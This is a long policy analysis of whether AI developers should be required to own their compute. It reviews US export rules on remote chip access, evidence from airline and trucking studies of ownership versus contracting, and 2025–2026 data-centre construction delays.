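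The percentages in these rules applied to computing power owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, and the national authorisation was for operators that owned their compute. Using ownership suited a law about shipments, since the owner usually imports the chips. But chips a developer rented abroad would have counted towards its supplier's limit and not its own. A developer that rented from several cloud companies could therefore have put far more than 7% of its work in one country, provided each supplier stayed within its own limit.

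Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS split an existing authorisation in two partly because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may use the computing.

Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework. It also warned, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. The administration formally rescinded the Framework in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the data-centre authorisations too. No company ever had to meet the location limits, so nobody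 knows whether they would have worked.

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It bases the licence requirement on who will use the computing, regardless of who owns the data centre. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are destined for a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. American operators abroad are not exempt from this requirement.

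Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is very little by the standards of frontier AI. If the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, reaching the 10²⁶ operations in American frontier AI laws would take over a decade:

758 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years

A low threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting up an order, and so does the way BIS calculates the total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one system. The wording also appears to add covered customers together, so a data centre that rented 80 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups would need a licence.

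The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later wants to rent 800 of them to a developer in Beijing, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips do not move. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller in a third country does not avoid the requirement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed when someone else uses the rented computing to train models for a covered company.

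Chip sellers have to investigate their customers' customers. "Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS expects a seller to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

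Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Those that continue serving these companies without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition they would be breaking. In practice, BIS probably has leverage over foreign data centres because they will want more American chips.

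The rule has two notable gaps. The licence requirement does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule's text also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. According to National Law Review's reading, a Chinese developer could rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering this rule, although its supplier would need a licence if the chips were in Malaysia.

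BIS also says that some of these arrangements needed a licence all along. It now interprets its 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a company from an embargoed country uses more than half the computing. On this reading, a Chinese customer using 600 chips in a data centre of 1,000 would fall below the new threshold but still be covered by the 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that providing computing was not an export.

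BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the new rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the agency's power to regulate remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed new legislation. A legislature writing a licensing law could avoid this dispute by stating that the regulator may control the use of computing.

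### The expected effect on Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The person estimated that the next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

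This worst case comes from one unnamed source, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so Moonshot may keep some of its access. If K4 is late, it would also be hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused, because American developers have become better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and this has slowed Moonshot too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the anti-distillation measures affect the later refinement of models, while limits on remote computing affect the large initial training runs that flagship models need.

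Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe. Europe offers no legal advantage above the threshold, because the rule applies to foreign data centres everywhere. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. A developer that already owned enough chips in China would have been in a stronger position, because BIS can stop the supply of new chips to a foreign data centre operator but cannot switch off chips a company already owns.

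### Controlling a chip and controlling a cloud

Heim and Egan (2023) advised BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that it could control cloud access much more precisely than chips. That precision is an argument for allowing some rental.

| What a government may want to control | Chips already sold | Computing rented from a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination, but not resale | The customer's location, if the provider checks it |
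| User | The buyer at the time of sale | The customer, for as long as the contract lasts |
| Use | Nothing after the sale | The amount of computing, which suggests the size of the project |
| Later changes in policy | No effect on how a buyer uses the chips | The provider can limit or stop access at any time |

Under one proposal, providers would identify any customer that used more than 10²⁶ operations and refuse service at that scale to companies on the US government's list of restricted entities. Other Chinese companies could keep renting, but the government would cut them off if the danger grew. Providers could set up warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

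This precision depends on a provider willing to investigate its customers and a government able to compel it to do so. A data centre in a third country earns money from its Chinese customers and has little reason to investigate them. The advantage of clouds over chip sales may also shrink, since researchers are working on mechanisms built into chips that could restrict how the chips are used after sale.

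Heim and Egan expected evasion, since a customer might hide behind a shell company or divide its work among several providers to keep each part below the threshold. They proposed checking who ultimately owns each customer and letting providers compare records without revealing their full customer lists. The 2026 rule includes the ownership checks, but its provision on linked data centres does not clearly cover a customer that rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected companies. Those chips would be hard to combine for one large training run, but the customer could still use them to serve users or run smaller experiments.

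Cost is a more serious objection to the 2026 rule than it was to the original proposal. Heim and Egan acknowledged that customer checks cost financial firms in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022, but replied that very few cloud customers would reach 10²⁶ operations. They estimated that a training run that large cost at least $350 million, at $5 per H100-hour. At the same price, renting the 758 H100s at BIS's threshold costs about $33 million a year, so the rule covers much smaller customers. Sellers must also check foreign data centres whose customers turn out to be innocent.

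Some of the cost falls on investors. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing could delay projects, reduce revenue from customers and lower the value of chips used as collateral. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that Asia now has more computing capacity than it can use. This suggests that data centres there are already losing business.

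Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban partly because it would send Chinese developers to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own supply. The 2026 rule addresses the first problem fairly well because it covers data centres of any nationality that use American chip technology, but it can't prevent developers from switching to Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. The switch looks slow for now, but a permanent ban gives Chinese developers more reason to pay for it.

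### What a licence should cover

A licensing law that applied only to companies that own chips would repeat the weakness of the early export controls, because an unlicensed developer could rent computing instead. To prevent this, the law would have to cover anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing, directly or through an intermediary, and anyone who has a model trained on their behalf. For remote access, BIS's rule depends on who owns the customer, not who owns the chips.

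Who possesses the chips still matters for judging whether they will stay where the seller sent them. The November rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without that licence, but it needs a licence to rent more than 758 H100s' worth of those chips to Chinese developers.

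A domestic licensing law would also need to avoid making renting riskier than owning. Clouds are useful to a regulator because it can cut off access to them, but losing access may leave Moonshot without a new flagship model for a year. If a regulator could stop a cloud company's service immediately but had to go to court to halt a developer's own machines, developers would have a reason to buy chips so that they were harder to stop. Controls on the model itself, like those of June 2026, do not create that incentive.

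## Regional airlines: a measured comparison of ownership and contract

Requiring developers to own their compute makes more sense if owners get a steadier supply than renters do. Some of the best measurements of this kind of effect come from American aviation, where large airlines pay smaller regional airlines to fly short routes. The large airlines own some of these partners and hire others under contract. Both kinds fly through the same airports in the same weather, so economists can compare their delays.

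### What an owner can do that a customer cannot

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms make some inputs themselves and buy others. Economists call owning the supplier of an input vertical integration. One of its main advantages is avoiding the gaps in contracts, which are incomplete because they cannot specify in advance what each side must do in every situation. Suppose a developer's agreement with a cloud company sets the number of chips, the price and the delivery date, and then a cooling failure disables half of a building that several customers share. If the contract doesn't specify whose machines to restore first, the cloud company decides, whereas a developer that owned the building would make that decision itself.

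Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025), in *What Does Governance Do?*, distinguish two explanations of why ownership might improve supply. The first is that an owner controls decisions. Oliver Williamson argued that an owner can adapt an input when something unforeseen happens, without having to persuade anyone. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which strengthens the owner's position in any bargaining. The second explanation, which draws on Bengt Holmström's work, is that an employer can supervise and reward its own staff but not a supplier's.

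Ownership also has drawbacks. In Grossman and Hart's theory, a supplier that no longer owns its assets has less reason to invest in them. For airlines, the drawback is higher wages. Large airlines hire independent regional airlines mainly because the regional airlines avoid the union-negotiated wages that large airlines must pay.

A customer can also get more from a supplier than the contract requires. In a relational contract, both sides keep informal promises because they value future business with each other. A cloud company with no legal duty to repair an important customer's machines first might still do so because it hopes to win that customer's next order.

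### Landing slots in bad weather

Airlines plan their schedules months ahead, and storms regularly disrupt them. When the weather makes normal traffic unsafe, the Federal Aviation Administration starts a ground delay programme, which reduces landings at the affected airport. At the more congested airports this happens on almost three-quarters of winter days. An airline then has fewer landing slots than flights, so it tries to delay or cancel a less important flight and give its slot to a more important one.

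It can do this freely with flights that it or its subsidiary operates. If an independent partner operates the flight, the airline has to ask the partner. The partner normally receives a flat fee for each flight, while the large airline sells the tickets and keeps the revenue. A partner that gives up a slot therefore has to rearrange its crews and planes for the airline's benefit. The contract can't settle this in advance because nobody knows when or where the airline will need a slot. Once the storm arrives, there is little time to negotiate.

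In *Does vertical integration affect firm performance?* (2010), Forbes and Lederman tested whether large airlines performed better when they owned their regional partners. They compared airlines that owned their partners with airlines that used independent ones, at the same airport on the same day, and measured delays and cancellations on the large airlines' own flights. Counting cancellations mattered because an airline can improve its punctuality figures by cancelling flights that would have been late.

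Airlines don't choose at random which partners to own, which makes the comparison harder. Forbes and Lederman (2009), in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, found that ownership was related to how often a route needed last-minute changes and how much those changes mattered to the rest of the network. If airlines own the partners that fly their most difficult routes, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of ownership. Comparing airlines at the same airport on the same day removes differences in local weather. To address the remaining differences, the 2010 study used instruments, which are factors that influence whether an airline owns its partner but should not affect delays in any other way.

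Airlines that owned their regional partners did systematically better than the others, and their advantage was larger in bad weather and at more congested airports. The difference between good and bad days is better evidence of an ownership effect than the average advantage, because airlines that were simply better run should have been more punctual in any weather, whereas slot swapping helps mainly when slots are scarce.

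These results cover only the large airlines' own flights. Passengers on those flights may have saved time partly because the airlines delayed or cancelled regional passengers' flights to free slots. Ownership let the large airlines choose which flights to delay, so the study doesn't establish that ownership reduced delays overall.

### Employees, subsidiaries and contractors

Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025) examine the punctuality of the outsourced flights themselves. Their study covers about 628,000 flights from early 2017. The airline's own staff operated 66% of them, regional airlines it owned operated 9%, and independent partners operated the remaining quarter.

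Forbes and colleagues compared flights that the same large airline sold on the same route, allowing for the day, hour and departure airport. An airline's ability to swap slots on a route depends on who operates its other flights there, so it should be about the same for every flight in the comparison. Any remaining difference should come from how well the company operating the flight manages the people working on it, for example in assigning crews and moving the plane out of the gate.

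Flights operated by the airline's own staff were delayed 6.7 minutes less than outsourced ones, compared with an average delay of 5.4 minutes across all flights. The gap was about 4.8 minutes on ordinary days. During a ground delay programme, it was about 8.5 minutes for flights that were not part of a slot exchange, perhaps because the crew's effort matters more when gates and runways are crowded.

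Differences between the planes weaken this comparison. Large airlines' own crews fly bigger aircraft than the independent partners do, and the two groups have no aircraft model in common in the data. Forbes and colleagues adjusted for the number of seats and put the gap at about 9 minutes for a 65-seat plane. The same equation gives about 5 minutes for a 76-seat plane, so the result depends a good deal on the adjustment. The large airline's employees also allocate the gates at every airport, whoever is flying. If they favour the bigger planes, which carry more passengers, part of the gap reflects gate priority rather than better crew management.

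Owned subsidiaries are easier to compare with independent partners because both fly the same regional jets. Subsidiaries' flights were only about 2 minutes less late than outsourced flights, or 3.6 minutes less late when both used the same model of plane. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the advantage is smaller because a subsidiary has its own managers, so the parent does not direct the crews itself.

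This is a reason to doubt that a licence should test for legal title. A developer whose own engineers run its machines resembles an airline flying with its own crews, while a laboratory that gets its chips from a separately managed division of its parent is closer to an airline using a subsidiary. Both would pass a title test, but the airline results suggest that the second arrangement brings much less of the benefit.

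### Partners with a future together

Earlier studies usually compared ownership with all contracts at once, grouping close partnerships with arrangements that either side would readily end. Forbes and colleagues separated these two kinds of contract, so they had to measure how much each relationship was worth.

Forbes and colleagues took their measure of a relationship's value from Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2022), in *Relationships Under Stress*. A partner that flies through bad weather has to give up slots more often, so it has more chances to break its promise to cooperate. A sensible airline would therefore give its worst-weather routes to partners that have a lot of future business to lose. On this reasoning, bad weather across a partner's routes indicates a valuable relationship. Forbes and colleagues calculated average rain, snow and freezing months for each of 38 pairs of airlines. On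 each measure, they classed a relationship as high-value unless it was in the lowest quarter, so most relationships counted as high-value.

The table gives their estimates for days without a ground delay programme. Each figure is the difference in average delay relative to independent partners in the lowest quarter on all three measures.

| Who operated the flight | Difference in delay |
|---|---|
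| The airline's own staff | 7.3 minutes shorter |
| A regional airline that it owned | 2.0 minutes longer |
| Independent partner with rainy routes | 7.4 minutes shorter |
| Independent partner with snowy routes | 1.8 minutes shorter |
| Independent partner with many freezing months | 7.4 minutes longer |

Partners in valuable relationships were as punctual as the airline's own staff by the rain measure. Forbes and colleagues conclude that relational contracts can substitute well for ownership, and that ownership's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with weak contracts. The subsidiaries did worse than the weakest group of independent partners, further evidence that ownership without direct management achieves little.

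The other two measures support the conclusion much less strongly. Snow shows only a small advantage, and freezing months show the opposite of what the method predicts. The paper presents this as an advantage for partners with few freezing months, but by its own reasoning those relationships should be less valuable. A partner that counted as high-value on all three measures would be only about 1.9 minutes less late than the weakest group, because the rain and freezing effects nearly cancel out. When the sample includes days with ground delay programmes, the rain effect also falls to between 1 and 5 minutes, and in several versions of the calculation it could be due to chance.

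Competence may also explain part of the rain result. An airline could give its rainy routes to its best-run partners, which would be punctual whatever future business they expected. The comparison within routes doesn't remove this problem, because the skill belongs to the partner.

The 2025 results qualify the 2010 study but don't overturn it. The 2010 study compared owned partners with independent partners of every kind, so some of the advantage it found for ownership may reflect a few poor relationships that a better contract or a different partner could have improved. But that study was about adapting schedules at short notice, and it found larger gains in bad weather. The clearest evidence that good partners match an airline's own staff concerns crew management on ordinary days. Contracts may still work as well as ownership in routine operation but less well in an emergency, when a regulator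 would care most about continuity.

A stronger test would follow the same two companies through a change of ownership. Lederman and Forbes proposed one in *What Changes with Ownership?*, using airlines that bought regional partners in the late 1990s and others that later sold theirs. In every case the two companies kept working together, so differences in skill between partners would not have affected the comparison.

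### When a promise can replace ownership

Forbes and colleagues also built a model of when an airline and its partner will keep an informal promise. The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose each unit of effort by a flight's crew is worth 10 to the airline, and the cost of effort is half its square. The best level is 10 units:

Value: 10 × 10 = 100
Cost: ½ × 10² = 50
Gain: 100 − 50 = 50

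An airline that employs the crew can see how hard it works and pay for exactly that effort. With an independent partner, it can only pay according to punctuality, which depends partly on luck. In the model the airline does best by giving the partner half the value of its punctuality, and the partner then chooses 5 units of effort:

Value: 10 × 5 = 50
Cost: ½ × 5² = 12.5
Gain: 50 − 12.5 = 37.5

An informal agreement could recover the missing 12.5. The airline promises a bonus of 50, enough to cover the cost of full effort, if the partner's crew works as hard as the airline's own would. No court would enforce the promise, so the airline could withhold the bonus after the crew had done the work. It would then lose the extra 12.5 in every later period, because the partner would return to the lower effort.

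Whether the airline pays depends on how much weight it gives the future. Call the value today of 1 received next period δ. A gain of 12.5 in every future period is then worth 12.5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) today, and the airline keeps its promise if that is at least 50:

12.5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 50, so δ ≥ 0.8

Below 0.8, the partner's effort falls short of what an owner would get. The exact figure depends on the assumptions about effort and cost, so it shouldn't be applied to real contracts. The more useful general result is that informal cooperation is most reliable when the parties deal with each other often, expect to continue, and can gain little by cheating once.

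The value of these relationships fell suddenly after the 2008 financial crisis. Gil and colleagues found that large airlines kept their relational contracts with regional partners but used them for fewer routes. An airline was less likely to keep outsourcing a route if its relationship with the partner had been less valuable before the crisis.

### What trucking adds

Studies of American trucking show that the best ownership arrangement can change with technology. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, used government surveys from 1987 and 1992 to examine whether drivers or trucking companies owned the trucks. A driver who owns a truck takes better care of it. But dispatchers often arrange the return load only when the truck is near its destination, and a driver who owns the truck can refuse that load, a right the industry calls "no forced dispatch". The company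 then has to bargain with the driver or risk losing a profitable load.

On-board computers recorded speed, braking and fuel use, so companies could check how their employees drove. As these devices spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks, especially on long hauls, where careless driving had been hardest to detect. Companies could now have the advantages of control and still get careful driving from drivers who didn't own their trucks.

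Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that different features of the same technology had opposite effects on whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Devices that monitored driving increased the use of companies' own trucks, because they made it easier to supervise drivers who also had to unload and sort goods. Devices that transmitted a truck's location and let dispatchers send messages increased the use of hired carriers, because a carrier with many customers could use the information to find a return load for a truck that would otherwise go home empty.

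A cloud company can similarly rent idle chips to another customer. A developer that owns its machines and has no other use for them gives up that saving, and one that contracts for dedicated capacity gives up much of it. SpaceX recovers some of it by renting chips to other developers. Baker and Hubbard's results show that the better arrangement depends on whether supervision or full use of the equipment is the bigger problem, and a legislature can't assume that the answer will stay the same. Baker and Hubbard say it is an open question whether their results apply outside trucking, so the results don't show that renting compute is cheaper.

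Trucking companies also distinguish private from hired trucks by who controls the truck's schedule, which is close to a control test. A private fleet may include leased trucks if the company can decide when they depart.

### How much of this applies to compute

Developers also have to adapt quickly, since chips fail during long training runs and demand from users can jump. A developer with dedicated servers, such as those CoreWeave provides to OpenAI, can usually move them from one job to another without asking anybody, so the contract already gives it the kind of control that large airlines got by owning their partners. But the provider still decides how quickly to repair a failed machine and how to share out power or cooling in an emergency. A contract can set priorities for some of these decisions, and a long relationship may help with the rest. The airline results suggest that employing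 the technicians would help too, whether or not the developer owned the chips.

Sharing scarce resources is a more serious problem for developers than for airlines. A regional airline that refuses to give up a slot avoids some trouble but doesn't win the large airline's passengers. A cloud company with its own AI laboratory has more to gain by refusing, because it could use the disputed chips to train a competing model. The airline estimates may therefore understate the value of ownership to a developer that rents from a rival.

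Ownership is less reassuring for a laboratory inside a large group. The large airlines benefited from owning regional partners because they could sacrifice a subsidiary's flight for a more valuable one. If Alphabet were short of chips, DeepMind could similarly gain or lose them, depending on whether Alphabet expected more profit from its models or its cloud customers.

The number of suppliers also matters. In *Does Supply Concentration Encourage Cooperation?*, Argyres, Gil and Zanarone (2025) found that a regional airline exchanged slots with a large airline more often when it operated a larger share of that airline's outsourced flights. They compared the same pair of companies at different airports, so a generally better relationship between the two could not explain the result. *Outsourcing Scope and Cooperation*, an earlier draft, explains that one partner's cooperation also benefits the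 large airline's other partners. A partner with a larger share of the flights receives more of that benefit itself, so it has more reason to cooperate.

The explanation fits only part of Anthropic's practice of renting from many suppliers, so it is at most a limited argument against that practice. If Amazon repairs a server quickly, that does little for Google's service to Anthropic, so a larger supplier would have no shared benefit to capture. The explanation fits better where one company supplies the racks and another the building, since each is useless without the other. A developer might get more cooperation by having one company deliver both, but it would then depend more on that company. A licensing authority concerned about continuity might reasonably prefer several suppliers that cooperate a little less.

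Relational contracts probably work less well for compute than for flights. Airlines and their partners deal with each other every day, so either can respond quickly to a broken promise. A developer may place a large order with a given supplier only once every couple of years. At a 12% annual return on capital, a payment two years away is worth about 0.80 of the same payment today:

1 ÷ 1.12² ≈ 0.80

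In the airline model, informal cooperation starts to fall short of ownership at about that point. A supplier that expects its customer to leave has even less reason to be helpful. If a law required OpenAI and Anthropic to own their compute by a fixed date, their cloud suppliers would all know when the relationship would end. Service could get worse in the years before the deadline, while the developers still depended on it.

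The airline evidence also comes from companies that were free to choose between owning and contracting. Large airlines knew that outsourced flights tended to be later, or could easily have found out, and still outsourced a quarter of the flights in the 2025 sample because it saved them money. A licence condition would force developers to own compute even when owning it costs them more than it is worth. That might be justified if interruptions harmed the public as well as the developer, but a few minutes' improvement in punctuality would not justify it.

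The biggest difference is the kind of delay. The airline studies measure minutes lost in daily operation, with planes and airports that already exist, whereas a developer waiting for a new data centre may lose months to construction. An airline can order its own crew to leave the gate sooner, but owning a construction site does not let a developer order the electricity company to connect it or a manufacturer to deliver a transformer.

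## Late data centres in 2025 and 2026: self-built and leased capacity

Data centres often open late, whether companies build them for themselves or lease them from a developer. The best-known estimates of how much capacity is late don't separate self-built from leased capacity. They also differ, mostly because they count different things, so individual projects are a better guide to whether ownership would have helped.

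### How much capacity is late

The most widely repeated figure comes from the energy research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which predicted in early 2026 that 30 to 50% of the world's large data-centre capacity due that year would open late. The firm had tracked 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts (MW), all announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 gigawatts (GW), were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months.

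Sightline's range was an informed guess. According to OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026), the firm reasoned that 26% of expected capacity had slipped in 2025 and another 10% of projects had moved their dates, so delays of 30 to 50% in 2026 "wouldn't be surprising". The forecast is hard to reconcile with the firm's own count of construction. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW were late, 8 to 11 GW would still open on time. With 5 GW under construction, another 3 to 6 GW would have had to go from no visible work to completion in about ten months. Either Sightline had missed a good deal of construction or its forecast was too optimistic.

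News reports then made the figure sound worse. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* and TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* both applied the range to the United States alone and counted cancellations as well as delays. Sightline's 16 GW was a worldwide total, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. Nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025, a record that Sightline expected 2026 to beat. Companies had promised almost three times that amount for 2026, so many projects could be late even in a record year.

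Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same range in July, citing a firm called Currence. Sightline's founders had announced in June that Currence was the firm's new name (Zou and Taylor, in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*), so the July report does not independently confirm the range.

SynMax, which analyses satellite images, measured construction more directly. In April it estimated that nearly 40% of American AI data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* explains that the company looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checks them against permits and public statements. SynMax also compares progress with benchmarks from the research group IIR Energy, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting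 Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, a developer owned by the investment company SoftBank, replied that their projects were on schedule. Their disagreement with SynMax may be partly about what the companies had promised. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is constructing ten buildings that Oracle will equip for OpenAI. SynMax treated the whole 1.4 GW campus as due in late 2026. In early April it saw building work on only one plot, and it thought even that building would probably be delayed until 2027. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that Vantage had given a late-2026 date only for the first building, where roofing was under way by mid-April. Epoch AI expected the full campus to be finished in late 2028.

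Even that first date was for handing the building to the tenant, not for running the chips. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is missing. OpenAI could therefore be on schedule by its own plan and still have no working chips at the site when SynMax's deadline passed.

A third firm, SemiAnalysis, rejects the high estimates altogether. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline counted speculative announcements that no careful analyst would have expected in 2026. They also say the two largest hyperscalers (the biggest cloud and internet companies) had more than 5 GW under construction for themselves alone. Their best example is Cloudburst, a Texas project that was due to deliver 50 MW of its planned 1.2 GW in 2026.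 Some public estimates listed the whole 1.2 GW for that year, overstating the capacity at risk by a factor of 24.

SynMax's figures partly support this objection. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that nearly 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 GW, had once been announced as opening in 2026, and that SynMax now considered about 200 projects, totalling 10 GW, likely to do so. Yet the typical construction time for projects that broke ground had fallen by five months. Much of the apparent lateness therefore comes from projects that never started construction.

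The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 400 industry executives for its *Data Center Market Pulse Check* (2026). They expected 66% of projects to be late, but an executive might count a project as late if it slipped by only two weeks.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Projects above 50 MW worldwide, including many not yet started | Extrapolation from 2025 and from the lack of construction | 30–50% of 2026 capacity late |
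| SynMax, as reported by Tom's Hardware | US projects due in 2026 | Satellite images compared with expected dates | Nearly 40% of projects at risk of slipping more than three months |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North American capacity that SemiAnalysis already considered realistic | Satellite images, permits and company filings | Year-end forecast moved about 1% for self-build and under 5% for colocation |
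| AlixPartners | Projects in North America, Europe and the Middle East | Survey of executives | 66% of projects expected to be late |

Later figures show a lot of construction but not how much of it was on time. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) found several projects running ahead of public expectations, while about 4.5 GW had moved to late 2027. By October, the regulatory research company RegLayer had counted at least 47 large American projects delayed or withdrawn by developers or blocked by authorities during the year, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. In November, Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* used satellite images to estimate that the United States had 65 GW of capacity operating and 58 GW under construction. Many of the buildings under construction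 are due after 2026, so the 58 GW is not comparable with Sightline's 5 GW.

### What a stable forecast can show

SemiAnalysis's forecasts are the closest thing to a direct comparison of self-built and leased capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that, over six months, the firm's forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, while its forecast for colocation changed by less than 5%. Leased capacity may have been a little less predictable, though a change of "less than 5%" could also have been 1%.

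These numbers measure forecast revisions, and a forecast can stay the same even when buildings are late. Suppose a landlord promises 200 MW for June, but SemiAnalysis has always expected it in November. If the building opens in November, the customer has waited five extra months, but the year-end forecast hasn't changed. Errors can also cancel out, since a site that slips into 2027 may offset another that opens early.

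The two groups also differ in experience. Hyperscalers have been building data centres for many years, while first-time developers account for almost half of the American pipeline, according to a Bloomberg column summarised in The Week's *Data centers*. In Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, Sightline's analysts said that smaller and newer companies had the worst delays. Any gap between self-build and colocation could therefore be due entirely to inexperience.

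SemiAnalysis also sells these forecasts, and the article presents their stability as proof that they are better than its competitors'. The firm warned clients about one of CoreWeave's late sites before CoreWeave announced the problem, which is some evidence of skill. But readers can't check its full forecasting record against the capacity that opened.

Companies do not always build faster for themselves. Meta's average construction time across its 11 projects was longer than the industry's, although it had the fastest single project in SynMax's review of 138 American sites. That project was the fastest because Meta installed chips in large fabric tents before the permanent buildings were ready.

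### Denton: one late building and three companies

Core Scientific owns and operates a site in Denton, Texas, that it was converting for CoreWeave, which planned to use it to supply OpenAI. In late 2024, Core Scientific told investors that it would begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the date slipped because an expansion of the site raised permitting problems and changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems forced a redesign of the building's infrastructure. Core Scientific then aimed to deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025, but satellite images from late October showed several buildings without the chillers needed to cool the chips.

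CoreWeave pushed back completion of the 260 MW Denton cluster by several months, partly because of storms. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, that rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days. A transformer fire may have added to the delay.

CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, a drop of $150 million at the midpoint. The customer accepted later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract (Gerut (2025), in *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*). Most of the revenue was therefore postponed rather than lost, though CoreWeave still had to pay interest on its debts in the meantime.

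OpenAI lost time. Epoch AI estimates that 600 MW supports about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the Abilene site. At that ratio, 260 MW would support about 217,000, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A contract extension gives the customer the same number of months of computing, but a rival may have released a better model by then.

Core Scientific had some protection from higher building costs. Its *Form 10-Q/A* states that its largest colocation customer, evidently CoreWeave, was paying for almost all of the work, and that Core Scientific's own contribution had a fixed cap. Such an arrangement gives the builder less reason to control costs, although the builder still earns no rent until it delivers the building.

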